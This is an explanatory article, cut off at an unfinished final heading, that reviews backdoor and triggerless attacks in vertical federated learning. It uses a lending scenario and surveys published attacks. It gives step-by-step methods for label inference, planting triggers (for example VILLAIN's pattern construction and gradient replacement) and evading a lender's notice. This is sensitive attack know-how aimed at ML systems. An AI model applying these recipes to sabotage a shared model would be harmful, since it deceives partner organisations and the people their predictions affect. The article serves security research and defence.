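# Backdoor attacks without a trigger in vertical federated learning

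## How vertical federated learning works, and where a dishonest party can act

In vertical federated learning (VFL), several organisations train one machine-learning model using different information about the same people or objects, without sharing their raw data with each other. VFL is a form of federated learning, which Google proposed in 2016 for training a model across millions of phones while the data stayed on the phones. The participants in VFL are usually a handful of companies or institutions, and they tend to come from different industries. For example, a bank and a retailer with many customers in common might train a model together.

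These organisations still need one another after training. Each holds only part of the model, so each must supply its part every time the model makes a prediction, and a dishonest participant can supply something false. Security research on this danger has mostly studied backdoors, in which an attacker tampers with training so that the finished model reacts to a secret pattern, called the trigger. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attacker in VFL can succeed without a trigger and without tampering with training.

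### A lender and four companies

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will repay. It knows which past borrowers repaid and which defaulted, but nothing else about them. Four companies hold data on the same people. A bank has their account balances, an online shop has their purchases, a mobile operator has their phone bills, and a payment company has their gas and electricity payments. The facts that describe a person are called features, and the outcome to predict is called the label. The lender is the active party, which holds the labels, runs the last part of the model and receives the predictions. The four companies are passive parties, which supply only features.

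A real lender would have at least the data from an application form, but the labels-only version keeps the roles distinct. It also matches the experiments of Liu and colleagues, who used one active party without features and four passive parties on four of their five datasets. The literature uses conflicting names for this arrangement. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022), the main survey of the field, calls a system "splitVFL" if the active party's part of the model learns during training and "aggVFL" if that part is a fixed formula. The triggerless paper uses "aggVFL" for any system whose active party has no features. The lender here has no features and a part that learns, so its system is "splitVFL" in the survey and "aggVFL" in the triggerless paper.

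Credit risk is one of the better documented uses of vertical federated learning. Outside data would help lenders judge applicants more reliably, but privacy concerns and legislation restrict access to it, according to *An Efficient and Robust System for Vertically Federated Random Forest* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022). In *A Vertical Federated Learning Method for Interpretable Scorecard* (2020), Zheng, Erihe and colleagues trained a scorecard for predicting loan defaults on 4,000,000 observations from a bank and a payment company in the same Chinese financial group. Six of the finished scorecard's nine variables came from the bank, and the other three, which covered household utility bills and mobile phone costs, came from the payment company. The joint model did roughly a tenth better than the bank's data alone on a standard measure of how well a score separates defaulters from the rest.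 The company researchers report that the group already uses the method in its credit business. Their model is a logistic regression, much simpler than the neural networks that the attack papers study.

WeBank, an online bank that Tencent founded in 2014, piloted the technique with a national electronic invoice centre to rate small firms. The trade outlet DigFin reported that the invoice data stayed on the centre's own servers. *Tree-based Models for Vertical Federated Learning* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lists the project as a real application, along with a risk-control product that Ant Group announced. It is less clear how widely the technique is used. The 2022 survey described significant growth in commercial projects, whereas *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) concluded that very few systems had reached real-world use. WeBank staff co-wrote both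 papers.

### Training

Before any computation, the lender defines the task. All parties agree on payment and the design of the networks, and they agree to take part in both training and prediction.

Then the parties match records. The mobile operator has customers who never borrowed from the lender, and it does not want to disclose who they are. Private set intersection, a cryptographic technique, finds the identifiers that all parties have in common without revealing the others. Afterwards every party has the same $N$ people in the same order, so record $i$ refers to the same applicant in every party's data.

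Most research takes this step for granted, perhaps too readily. Wu and colleagues sampled pairs of databases from WikiDBs, a corpus of 100,000 databases drawn from Wikidata, and examined those related closely enough to make joint training conceivable. Only 0.2% of these pairs matched completely, record for record, and 70.9% had columns in common but no exact matches. Customer files should match far better than Wikidata tables when both companies have their customers' phone numbers. Still, testing an attack on perfectly matched rows gives it an advantage.

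Next comes the forward pass. Write $x_i^k$ for the features that company $k$ holds about applicant $i$. The company feeds them into its own network, the bottom model $f_k$, whose adjustable numbers (its parameters) are $\theta_k$:

$$e_i^k = f_k(\theta_k;\, x_i^k), \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, 4.$$

The output $e_i^k$ is an embedding, a vector of numbers that summarizes what the company's features imply about the applicant. The numbers have no obvious meaning to a person reading them. The company sends the embedding to the lender but not the features themselves.

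The lender aggregates the four embeddings, often by placing them end to end in one long vector:

$$e_i = \mathrm{agg}(e_i^1, e_i^2, e_i^3, e_i^4).$$

It then runs the top model, its own network with parameters $\varphi$, to get a prediction:

$$\hat{y}_i = \mathrm{pred}(\varphi;\, e_i).$$

During training the lender knows the true label $y_i$, so it can score the prediction. The loss is the average error over the records:

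$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\hat{y}_i, y_i).$$

A common choice for $\ell$ is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If the borrower repaid, the loss for that record is about 0.1 if the model put the chance of repayment at 0.9, and about 2.3 if it put the chance at 0.1.

The backward pass reduces this loss. A gradient is a list of slopes: it tells how much the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each number. The lender computes the gradient for its own parameters $\varphi$ and adjusts them. It also computes the gradient for every embedding it received and returns each company's share. The company then finishes the calculation with the chain rule:

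$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_k} = \sum_{i} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_i^k}\,\frac{\partial e_i^k}{\partial \theta_k}.$$

Only the lender can compute the first factor, which depends on the labels and the top model, and only company $k$ can compute the second, which depends on its own network and features. The company moves $\theta_k$ a small step against the gradient, and the parties repeat the cycle on batch after batch of records until the loss stops falling.

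The mobile operator sees only its own features, its own embeddings and the gradients returned for them. It does not see the labels, the other three companies' embeddings or any part of the top model. The lender sees all four embeddings but no raw features. This separation is imperfect, because a passive party can often infer labels from what it legitimately receives, but it is why companies agree to take part.

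Some systems also encrypt the embeddings and gradients, so that the lender computes on numbers it cannot read. This protects privacy, but Liu and colleagues point out in their survey that it does little against an attacker who wants a wrong prediction, because encryption preserves the result of the computation. A false embedding therefore affects the prediction in the same way whether or not it is encrypted.

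### Prediction

When a new applicant arrives, the lender sends the applicant's identifier to the four companies. Each company looks up its features for that applicant, runs its bottom model and returns an embedding. The lender aggregates the embeddings and runs the top model, as in the forward pass during training, but no label exists yet and the lender sends no gradient back.

All four companies have to supply an embedding for each prediction, because the top model learned to work from the four together and the lender has neither the features nor the bottom models needed to produce a missing one. This also makes it hard to remove a company under suspicion. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, regard exclusion as impractical, since the remaining parties would typically have to rebuild the system from scratch.

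By contrast, participants in horizontal federated learning, the better-known branch, hold the same kinds of features about different people. In Google's example, a keyboard that suggests the next word, each phone holds text typed by a different user. Each phone trains a full model on its own text and sends its parameter changes to a server, which combines them and sends the result back. At the end, every participant has a complete copy of the model and uses it without the others.

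In horizontal federated learning, an attacker on one phone has no part in another phone's predictions. To influence them, the attacker must plant a backdoor in the shared model before training ends, and something in the victim's input must later activate it. Liu and colleagues say this is why horizontal attackers have to implant a trigger. They infer that a vertical attacker may not need to, because the lender asks the attacker for a contribution to every prediction.

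The inference is correct about access, but a party with access may still be unable to control the prediction. In a toy version of the lender's system, each embedding is a single number and the top model adds the four, with a positive total meaning "will repay". For one applicant, the honest numbers are −1.2, −0.8, −0.5 and +0.3, so the total is −2.2 and the lender refuses the loan. If the payment company, the fourth party, sends +4 instead of +0.3, the total becomes +1.5 and the lender approves the loan, though nobody has changed the model. In a real system, however, the embedding has many dimensions and the payment company cannot inspect the top model. It has to work out which values move the prediction towards "will repay", and how large they must be to outweigh the embeddings of the three honest companies, which it never sees.

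### Backdoors and adversarial examples

In a standard backdoor attack, the attacker plants an association between a pattern, called the trigger, and an output during training, then activates it later. In the lender's case, the payment company might add a fixed pattern to its embeddings for some borrowers who repaid, and the top model would learn to associate the pattern with repayment. Later, the company could add the same pattern to the embedding of an applicant who is likely to default, and the model would predict repayment. In VFL, the attacker can put the trigger into its raw features or directly into the embedding. If it uses the embedding, it doesn't have to produce features that look plausible.

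Zhao and colleagues write the attacker's goal as a condition on the top model. With the payment company as attacker, $\tilde{e}_i^4$ for its embedding with the trigger and $t$ for the class it wants, the condition is

$$\mathrm{pred}\big(\varphi;\, \mathrm{agg}(e_i^1, e_i^2, e_i^3, \tilde{e}_i^4)\big) = t.$$

They add that the model must keep its normal accuracy whenever the attacker sends an honest embedding, and that the active party must not notice the poisoning. Two numbers measure part of this goal. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked records that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Main task accuracy (MTA) is the model's accuracy on records that nobody has tampered with. A sharp drop in MTA would reveal the backdoor, because the lender would see its ordinary predictions get worse.

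An adversarial example involves no planting. It is an input that someone alters after honest training so that the model gets it wrong. The classic recipe is the fast gradient sign method, which moves every feature a small distance $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x}\right).$$

An adversarial example exploits weaknesses the model already has. If the lender discarded its model and trained a new one with honest partners, a backdoor would normally be gone, because nobody would have taught the new model the pattern. Adversarial examples would still be possible, though the attacker might have to compute new ones. The method for computing them requires a gradient, which a passive party does not receive at prediction time.

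Papers on VFL do not always distinguish the two. In their survey, Liu and colleagues classify adversarial examples, random noise and even missing features as "non-targeted" backdoor attacks, meaning attacks that aim to cause wrong answers in general. A targeted attack aims to cause one particular wrong answer, such as "will repay", and is the kind a dishonest company in the lender's system would find worth the effort.

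### What the attacker does in training, and what it knows

An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but records and analyses everything it legitimately sees. A malicious party departs from the protocol. Trigger-based attacks in VFL need a party that is malicious from the start. During training, it sends altered embeddings or manipulates the gradients it receives before updating its bottom model, and later it sends the trigger.

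Liu and colleagues assume less misconduct in the triggerless paper. Every passive party trains as agreed, though the attacker keeps copies of its embeddings and of the gradients it receives. It starts sending false embeddings only at prediction time, without help from other parties. A lender that audited the training run would therefore find nothing wrong.

They describe this as a more stringent security assumption, which is fair with respect to the attacker's conduct. But the attacker still needs to know the labels of a few records. They defend this requirement on the grounds that such records may be public or for sale, and that the parties to a joint project typically share a few examples before training. Zhao and colleagues reject the premise. They argue that the active party has no obligation to disclose the task, and that in practice a passive party is unlikely to know even how many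 classes there are, let alone what they mean.

That objection seems too strong for lending in one respect. DigFin reported that the model WeBank built with the invoice centre was strictly limited to measuring the credit risk of small firms, so the centre presumably knew what the model was for. It could not tell from that alone which firms had defaulted.

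## How a party without labels works out which records belong to which class

The payment company in the lender's system has an embedding for every past borrower, but it does not know who repaid. It could send random numbers instead of a real embedding and perhaps cause a wrong prediction, but it could not choose the prediction. To get a particular applicant approved, it needs an embedding that the top model associates with repayment, and the obvious source is the embeddings of borrowers who repaid. It may also want to falsify only the embeddings of likely defaulters, so it has to recognise them. Attackers who use a trigger need labels even earlier, because they have to attach the trigger to training records of the class they want.

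Label inference means working out these labels from what a passive party holds. Much of the later work builds on *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which found that a passive party can use its trained bottom model to infer labels. In one experiment, two parties each held half of every picture in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and only one party had the labels. After joint training, the other party added new layers to its bottom model and trained the result on its unlabelled pictures and ten labelled ones, one per class. It then labelled 65.5% of the training pictures correctly, compared with 11.6%, little better than guessing, when the bottom model had not gone through joint training. With 40 labelled pictures, it labelled 80.2% correctly with joint training and 17.0% without.

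### Why training separates the classes

Joint training has this effect because the lender's corrections depend on the label. Take the simplest top model, a single layer. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that a borrower repays, let $y$ be 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 otherwise, and let $u$ be the weights that the top model applies to the payment company's embedding $e^4$. With cross-entropy loss, the lender returns the gradient

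$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial e^4} = (p - y)\,u.$$

Training moves the embedding against the gradient. The embedding moves in the direction of $u$ if the borrower repaid, because $p - y$ is then negative, and in the opposite direction if the borrower defaulted. Over many rounds, this separates the embeddings of the two groups.

The payment company's features limit how far the embeddings of the two classes can separate. The bottom model computes an embedding from features alone, so two borrowers with identical utility payments get identical embeddings even if only one defaulted. The correction also shrinks as the prediction $p$ approaches the label $y$. If the bank's data already make the prediction nearly right, training changes the payment company's embeddings very little. The separation therefore depends on a correlation between the attacker's features and the label, and the triggerless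 attack later uses the same correlation to push a prediction towards "will repay".

### What gradients reveal

The payment company does not know $u$, but under this formula the gradients for borrowers who repaid all point one way and those for defaulters point the opposite way. So the company can sort the training records into two groups without labels, though it still needs a labelled borrower or some other clue to tell which group repaid. With a deeper top model the directions vary, but gradients for the same class still tend to lie close together. Liu and Lyu (2022), in *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning*, grouped them by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors regardless of length.

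The length of a gradient also gives information about the label. Suppose the model predicts a 0.9 chance of repayment for two borrowers, and one of them defaults. The error $|p - y|$ is 0.9 for the defaulter and 0.1 for the other, so the defaulter's gradient is nine times as long. Liu, Lou and colleagues' (2024) survey of these attacks, *Label Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning*, describes one that uses this difference when there are two classes and one is rare.

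The leak is worst when the active party has no trained top model and just adds up the scores each passive party gives to each class. The gradient for class $c$ is then $p_c - 1$ if $c$ is the true class and $p_c$ otherwise, so the true class is the only one with a negative gradient. Fu and colleagues recovered every training label this way on all six of their datasets. The method fails on the lender's system because the trained top model mixes the signs before the gradient reaches the payment company.

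A party willing to break the protocol can also test records during training. VILLAIN, a trigger-based attack that Bai and colleagues published in 2023, replaces one record's embedding with another's and checks the gradient that comes back. A large gradient suggests that the two records belong to different classes. An honest-but-curious party cannot run this test, since it would have to send a false embedding.

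The payment company receives no gradients at prediction time, so it can use them to infer labels only for the training records. For a new applicant, it has to rely on its bottom model and the embeddings that model produces.

### From embeddings to labels

Liu and colleagues use embeddings for label inference in the triggerless attack. The attacker starts with auxiliary data, meaning a few records whose labels it knows, and proceeds in three steps:

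1. It runs the known records through its trained bottom model and averages the embeddings of each class. If $A_c$ is the set of known records in class $c$, the average is $\bar{a}_c = \frac{1}{|A_c|}\sum_{i \in A_c} e_i^4$.
2. It takes the embeddings it recorded in the last round of training and divides them into as many clusters as there are classes. One common method, K-means, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until nothing changes.
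3. It gives each cluster the label of the known average that it matches. The central point of the cluster becomes the class centre.

Suppose the payment company's embeddings have two dimensions and it knows the outcome for two of eight borrowers, A and E.

| Borrower | Embedding | What the company knows | Actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | repaid | repaid |
| B | (3, 1) | nothing | repaid |
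| C | (3, 3) | nothing | repaid |
| D | (4, 3) | nothing | defaulted |
| E | (0, −1) | defaulted | defaulted |
| F | (−1, 0) | nothing | defaulted |
| G | (−1, −2) | nothing | defaulted |
| H | (−2, −1) | nothing | defaulted |

The company knows one borrower per class, so the averages in the first step are A and E. K-means starts from those two points and puts A to D in one cluster and E to H in the other. The centres then move to (3, 2) and (−1, −1), and no borrower changes cluster after that. The company labels the first cluster "repaid" and the second "defaulted", and gets seven of the eight right. It is wrong about D, who paid every utility bill on time but defaulted on the loan.

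A new applicant has the embedding (0, 1), which is exactly 2 away from both A and E, so using the known borrowers alone would result in a tie. The class centre for "repaid" is about 3.2 away and the one for "defaulted" is about 2.2 away, so the company infers that this applicant would default.

The mistake about D moves the centre for "repaid" only slightly, from about (2.7, 1.7) to (3, 2). Liu and colleagues similarly argue that their attack is "minimally influenced" by how well label inference works, though they also list the attack's dependence on inference accuracy as a limitation.

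### How often the inferred labels are right

In the triggerless paper's main experiments, the attacker knew one labelled example per class. The table gives the share of labels the attacker inferred correctly, first with several passive parties and then with a single passive party that held all the features.

| Dataset | Classes | Several passive parties | One passive party |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 55.2% (four parties) | 73.2% |
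| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 51.4% (four parties) | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10 | 20.7% (four parties) | 21.5% |
| CINIC-10 (photographs) | 10 | 21.0% (four parties) | 17.4% |
| Criteo (advertising clicks) | 2 | 65.5% (three parties) | 65.1% |

Guessing would get 10% on the first four datasets. The accuracy of about 55% on MNIST is well above that, but at about 21% on CIFAR-10, roughly four labels in five were wrong. A party with the whole picture did hardly better on CIFAR-10, so missing features do not explain the result. The clustering method may be part of the problem, since Fu and colleagues got 65.5% from half of each picture and the same number of labelled examples, although they also used a larger bottom model.

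The Criteo figure is harder to judge, because the percentage of correct labels can overstate an attacker's success if one class is much larger than the other. If 95% of borrowers repaid, a company that labelled everyone "repaid" would be right 95% of the time without finding any defaulters. Zhao and colleagues therefore score label inference by macro-averaged F1. The F1 score of a class combines the share of records assigned to the class that belong to it with the share of its true members that the attacker found. The macro average gives every class equal weight, so the same company would score about 0.49 out of 1.

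How well these methods work depends heavily on the attacker's features. On Criteo, Fu and colleagues found that an attacker who followed the protocol and held an eighth of the features could hardly infer labels, whereas one who held more than 35% inferred them correctly over 65% of the time.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, go further and dispute that bottom models represent labels well. The paper has the same first author as the triggerless attack, which relies on bottom models representing labels well. They measured the mutual information between the labels and each layer's output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The highest value in the top model was between 13 and 307 times the highest in the bottom models, and the gap widened as they added passive parties. They also gave the models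 three new tasks in which the labels no longer followed the natural groupings of the features. On these tasks, existing label inference attacks became much less accurate, and some failed entirely.

The experiments are more convincing than the accompanying proof, which is meant to show that label information grows with each layer. The proof assumes that, given a layer's output, the original features provide no further information about the label. But a bottom model computes its output from the features alone, so the output cannot contain label information that the features lack. If the assumption holds, the amount of label information therefore stays the same throughout the bottom model. The rise measured there probably reflects how easily the estimator could extract the information.

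Their result is compatible with Fu's. Joint training can give the attacker a useful summary of its features, and if those features correlate with the label, a few known labels are then enough to infer others. Late utility payments plausibly correlate with loan defaults. The payment company would have much less success if the lender were predicting something unrelated to how people pay their bills.

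Zhao and colleagues compared how well gradients and embeddings cluster over the course of training. Gradients were informative only early on, while embeddings became useful only once the bottom model had begun to extract relevant information. The formula above suggests that gradients become less informative because they shrink towards zero as the predictions become accurate. The triggerless attacker partly avoids this timing problem by using embeddings from the last round, but it cannot control how much its bottom model has learned by then.

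Zhao and colleagues also tested how much wrong labels hurt an attack. They gave labels of controlled quality to LFBA, a trigger-based attack from *Label-Free Backdoor Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025). On datasets where LFBA worked, such as Vehicle, lowering label quality by 20% could cut the attack success rate by more than 25%. On Satellite, LFBA failed even with the true labels. LFBA's own label inference did well on Vehicle but failed on Satellite and on PTB-XL, a medical dataset. These results may not carry over to the triggerless attack, which the benchmark does not include, because a wrong label makes LFBA put its trigger on the wrong training record, whereas a class centre can tolerate some wrong labels.

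### Whether the attacker would have labelled records

Zhao and colleagues doubt that a passive party would know enough about the task to have any labelled records. They think the party is even less likely to know the full set of classes than to know one target class, and the triggerless attack needs a labelled example from every class.

One paper proposes a "practical threat model" in which the attacker has the ordinary powers of a passive party but no prior knowledge of the task. The attacker does not know what the classes mean, what the full set of labels is, or which records belong to the target class. The paper concludes that none of the existing attacks it reviewed is feasible under these conditions. An attacker could instead cluster the training records and give each cluster a provisional label and its own trigger. After deployment, it could send altered queries and observe the responses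 to learn what the classes mean.

A triggerless attacker might be able to do something similar. The payment company could have an employee apply for a loan, send one of its class centres as that employee's embedding, and see whether the lender approves. If its clusters were good enough, it would learn which class that centre represents without any labelled records.

Attack papers respond in different ways to the benchmark's objection that attackers lack task labels. The triggerless paper says that partners usually share a few examples before training, but it gives no evidence, and partners could share features without labels. Fu and colleagues suggest that a company could buy labels from its own employees, which is easy to imagine in lending, since employees who have borrowed know whether they repaid. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LEA*, argue that a passive party often knows the number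 of classes because it has to receive information about the training. Shen and colleagues accept the objection and designed LFBA to work from gradients alone. The benchmark nevertheless lists LFBA among the attacks that need labels from the target class.

Jiang and colleagues also show how an attacker might do without labelled records. The attacker clusters its own features and tries every way of assigning the classes to the clusters. For each assignment it trains a simulated model for one round, and it keeps the assignment whose gradients best match the real ones from the first round of joint training. This takes two trials for two classes but 3,628,800 for ten, so a second version splits the task into two-class problems and needs on the order of $n^3$ trials for $n$ classes. For the method to work, the attacker must know the number of classes and have features that cluster well. If there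 is a trained top model, its initial weights must also have the same sign as those in the attacker's simulation, which an attacker could not normally count on.

In lending, a simpler clue might be enough. Most borrowers repay, so the larger of two clear clusters probably contains those who did. The survey of label leakage lists such imbalance as a form of auxiliary data. The objection in the benchmark paper is therefore weak when the task has two classes and the partners know its purpose, but much stronger when the task has many classes that the active party keeps secret.

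## How a trigger is planted during training

To plant a trigger, the payment company picks a small share of the borrowers it believes repaid their loans and adds the same pattern to its features or embedding for each one. The top model learns to associate the pattern with repayment, and the company can later add the pattern to the record of any applicant it wants approved.

The company cannot change the labels because only the lender has them. An attacker who controlled the whole training set could put the pattern on defaulters and relabel them as borrowers who repaid, which researchers call a dirty-label attack. A passive party can only carry out a clean-label attack. It puts the pattern on records that already have the label it wants, and the model learns from the lender's correct labels to associate the pattern with that label.

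### Why the top model learns the pattern

The single-layer top model from the previous section shows how this works. As before, $u$ stands for the weights on the payment company's embedding $e^4$, $p$ for the predicted probability of repayment, and $y$ for the label. Let $E$ be the pattern and $\lambda$ the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. When the company sends $e^4 + E$, one step changes the weights by

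$$\Delta u = \lambda\,(y - p)\,(e^4 + E).$$

For a borrower who repaid, $y$ is 1, so the weights move in the direction of $E$. The embeddings differ between borrowers, but $E$ is the same each time, so its effect accumulates. Eventually, adding $E$ to any applicant's embedding raises the predicted chance of repayment.

The step shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. If the rest of a borrower's data already make repayment look nearly certain, the model learns almost nothing from the pattern. To address this, Xuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning*, gave each chosen record the features of a randomly selected record before adding the pattern. The attacker's share of the record then no longer helps to predict the label, so the model relies more on the pattern. On CIFAR-10, where they poisoned 1% of the training pictures, this swap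 raised the attack success rate from 46% to 95%. They named their attack BadVFL, but this report calls it BadVFL* because another attack has the same name.

The formula also gives the effect of a wrong label. If a borrower in the chosen group actually defaulted, $y$ is 0 and the weights move away from $E$. Suppose 90% of borrowers repay and the model predicts 0.9 for all of them. Each borrower who repaid then moves the weights towards $E$ by an amount proportional to 0.1, and each defaulter moves them away by an amount proportional to 0.9, so one defaulter cancels nine borrowers who repaid. A group with 10% defaulters, the same share as among all borrowers, would have no net effect on the weights. The attacker therefore needs a group with a smaller share of defaulters. The group can be small, so the attacker can choose the records it is surest about.

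### VILLAIN

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VILLAIN*, add the pattern directly to the embedding. Their attacker starts with one labelled record of the target class and finds more with the embedding-swapping test described in the previous section. It then builds the pattern as follows:

1. It calculates the standard deviation of each element of its embedding, which measures how much that element varies across records, and selects the elements that vary most.
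2. It averages the standard deviations of the selected elements to get $\delta$, and multiplies the result by a factor $\beta$, which is 0.4 by default.
3. It adds $\beta\delta$ to the first two selected elements, subtracts it from the next two, and continues in the same way.

For example, an embedding might have six elements with standard deviations of 0.5, 2, 1, 3, 0.2 and 2. If the company selects four elements, it takes the second, third, fourth and sixth. Their average standard deviation is 2, so the shift is 0.8 and the pattern is (0, +0.8, +0.8, −0.8, 0, −0.8). Adding this pattern changes a borrower's embedding from (1.0, 2.5, −0.3, 4.2, 0.2, 1.5) to (1.0, 3.3, 0.5, 3.4, 0.2, 0.7).

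The factor $\beta$ limits the size of the pattern. A shift of 0.4 standard deviations is well within the ordinary variation of a typical selected element, and the lender would find it harder to notice on elements that vary a lot. But the limit applies to each element separately, so if two elements normally rise and fall together, a pattern that raises one and lowers the other can produce a combination that no honest record has. Zhao and colleagues found that VILLAIN's pattern can push embeddings outside their normal distribution.

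Because the attacker adds the pattern to the embedding instead of overwriting part of it with fixed values, the poisoned embeddings still differ from one another. During training the attacker also varies the pattern at random, leaving out some elements and multiplying the rest by a factor between 0.6 and 1.2, which makes the top model less dependent on one exact version. At prediction time the attacker sends the full pattern. On CIFAR-10, with the same method of label inference, a simple overwriting pattern succeeded 24% of the time and VILLAIN's succeeded 99% of the time. The overwriting pattern also had no random variation, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed.

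The attacker also raises its own learning rate early in training, before it begins to infer labels, so that its bottom model learns faster than the other parties' and the top model comes to depend more on the attacker's embeddings. It lowers the rate again when it starts the attack. The lender may have assigned a learning rate to every party, but it cannot easily check which rate a party uses, because each party updates its bottom model on its own machines.

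In the 2023 experiments, two parties each held half of the features, and the attacker poisoned 1% of the training records. VILLAIN succeeded more than 90% of the time on all six datasets, including one on consumer credit, and took two to nine passes through the training data to plant the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues measured much lower success rates in 2026, when they ran VILLAIN under the same conditions as other attacks.

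### An attack from 2020

In July 2020, three WeBank researchers, Liu, Yi and Chen, showed in *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning* that a party without labels could insert a backdoor in vertical federated learning. Three years later, Bai and colleagues incorrectly called their own work the first attempt at a backdoor attack in this setting. Xuan and colleagues used the 2020 attack as their baseline.

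The 2020 attack, known as gradient replacement, mainly changes the attacker's own bottom model. The attacker knows one record of the target class and saves the gradient that the lender returns for it. Whenever a record with the trigger comes up, the attacker updates its bottom model with the saved gradient, multiplied by ten in most experiments, instead of the gradient returned for that record. The bottom model gradually learns to turn the trigger into an embedding that the top model associates with the target class.

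A top model that is still learning can undo this, because it can associate the altered embeddings with the records' true labels. To prevent that, the attacker sends random numbers for these records throughout training and sends the altered embeddings only at prediction time. Against a top model that learned, the attack succeeded on NUS-WIDE, a dataset of pictures with text tags, and failed on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Bai and colleagues therefore could not have claimed to be first, even for systems with a trained top model, though their attack was more successful on MNIST.

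### Where the pattern goes, and what the attacker must know

Later attacks differ in where they put the pattern and what they assume the attacker knows. The other attack named BadVFL (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) appeared a few months before VILLAIN. BackSplitVFL (He et al., 2024) and LFBA (Shen et al., 2025) followed. The table draws partly on a comparison by Zhao et al.

| Attack | Where the pattern goes | Pattern | Labelled records needed |
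|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient replacement (2020) | Features | Fixed | One from the target class |
| BadVFL (2023) | Features | Position chosen for each picture | Some from every class |
| BadVFL* (2023) | Features | Fixed | One from the target class |
| VILLAIN (2023) | Embedding | Same design for every target class | One from the target class |
| BackSplitVFL (2024) | Embedding | Depends on the target class | Several from the target class |
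| LFBA (2025) | Features | Fixed | None, according to its authors; target-class records, according to Zhao and colleagues |

BadVFL* has the simplest pattern, a white square in the middle of the attacker's half of the picture. BadVFL chooses where to put its pattern using a saliency map, which shows how strongly a change in each part of a picture would affect the loss. The attacker uses its labelled records to train a substitute for the lender's top model and computes the map from that substitute. It then puts the pattern in the most sensitive window of three by three or five by five pixels. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 85% of the time with this placement, compared with 62% with random placement.

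BadVFL also pairs the target class with a source class, whose records the attacker wants the model to get wrong. The attacker adds the pattern to source-class pictures and submits them in place of its own share of some target-class records. The lender then trains on source-class pictures that have the pattern but carry target-class labels. (In the paper's general description, the doctored pictures replace source-class records, but training on the lender's labels would then make the model ignore the pattern.) The attack is easier if the two classes already have similar embeddings. When the attacker poisoned 5% of the data, the attack succeeded 84% of the time with dogs and cats, the closest pair, and 72% with a randomly chosen pair.

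Xuan and colleagues, and later Shen and colleagues, found that the model tends to learn a record's original features and neglect the trigger. LFBA selectively switches the poisoned samples to disrupt this tendency. BackSplitVFL caps its pattern at the largest values found in honest embeddings. Zhao and colleagues point out that such values are highly unusual, so a lender that flagged the most extreme 1% of embeddings could easily detect the pattern.

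A pattern in the embedding gives the attacker direct control over what the lender receives, while a pattern in the features must first pass through the bottom model, which may weaken it. Bai and colleagues also tried patches on pictures. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, the smallest patch succeeded 42% of the time and the largest 99%. The need for plausible features seems a smaller drawback in practice, since no other party sees them. In their attack on the Criteo advertising data, Naseri and colleagues set half of the attacker's numerical features to a value outside the usual range.

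Patterns in features may have an advantage that these papers do not explore, because someone outside the company could activate them. If the payment company had planted a pattern based on an unusual bill amount, an accomplice could pay a bill of that amount and then apply for a loan. The backdoor would then work even if the company ran its bottom model honestly. With a pattern in the embedding, the company has to intervene in each prediction itself.

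### Collusion and newer designs

The attacks described so far assume a single attacker or treat collusion as an extension. In *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025) designed an attack for a group of attackers. In most of their experiments, five of ten passive parties worked together.

The colluding parties find the target-class records before joint training begins. They share raw features with one another and need labels for fewer than 1% of the records, for example 350 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. Each party then trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a short code and can generate new records from such codes. An extra loss term pulls the codes of target-class records together and pushes the codes of other records away. Each party uses the codes to list the records it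 believes belong to the target class, and the group keeps those that appear on more than half of the lists.

Each party holds only part of the pattern, so if the parties choose different records, the top model often receives an incomplete trigger. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack succeeded about 79% of the time with voting and 25% without it, although the results varied widely between runs. The group can either divide one large pattern among its members or give each member a small one. In both cases, it also replaces the real features of the chosen records with generated ones, which serves a similar purpose to the swap in BadVFL*. When the group divided one pattern, leaving out this replacement reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 98% to 12%.

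The group carrying out this attack does not use the lender's gradients to infer labels, though its members still need them for ordinary training. Altering the gradients is therefore less likely to stop the group from finding the right records. But the group also cannot use the separation of classes that joint training produces, and has to rely on how well the raw features distinguish the classes. Raw features distinguish types of clothing in pictures more easily than they distinguish borrowers who will repay a loan from those who won't. Lee and colleagues had in mind networks of sensors or drones that an adversary has taken over. In the lender's system, several companies would have to conspire and share the customer data that they joined a federated system to keep private.

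In *Silent Poisoning*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose one attack on features and another on embeddings. The first uses the gradients exchanged during training to make small changes to the attacker's inputs, which shift the link between inputs and labels. It needs no substitute for the top model. The second steers the attacker's embeddings towards those typical of the target class. Both attacks penalise departures from normal statistics, and the researchers measure how consistent the altered data are with honest data. This addresses Zhao and colleagues' criticism that earlier attacks limited the size of a pattern without checking whether the resulting embeddings looked normal to the lender. Li, Ma and colleagues report high success rates and low detectability.

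### What planting costs the attacker

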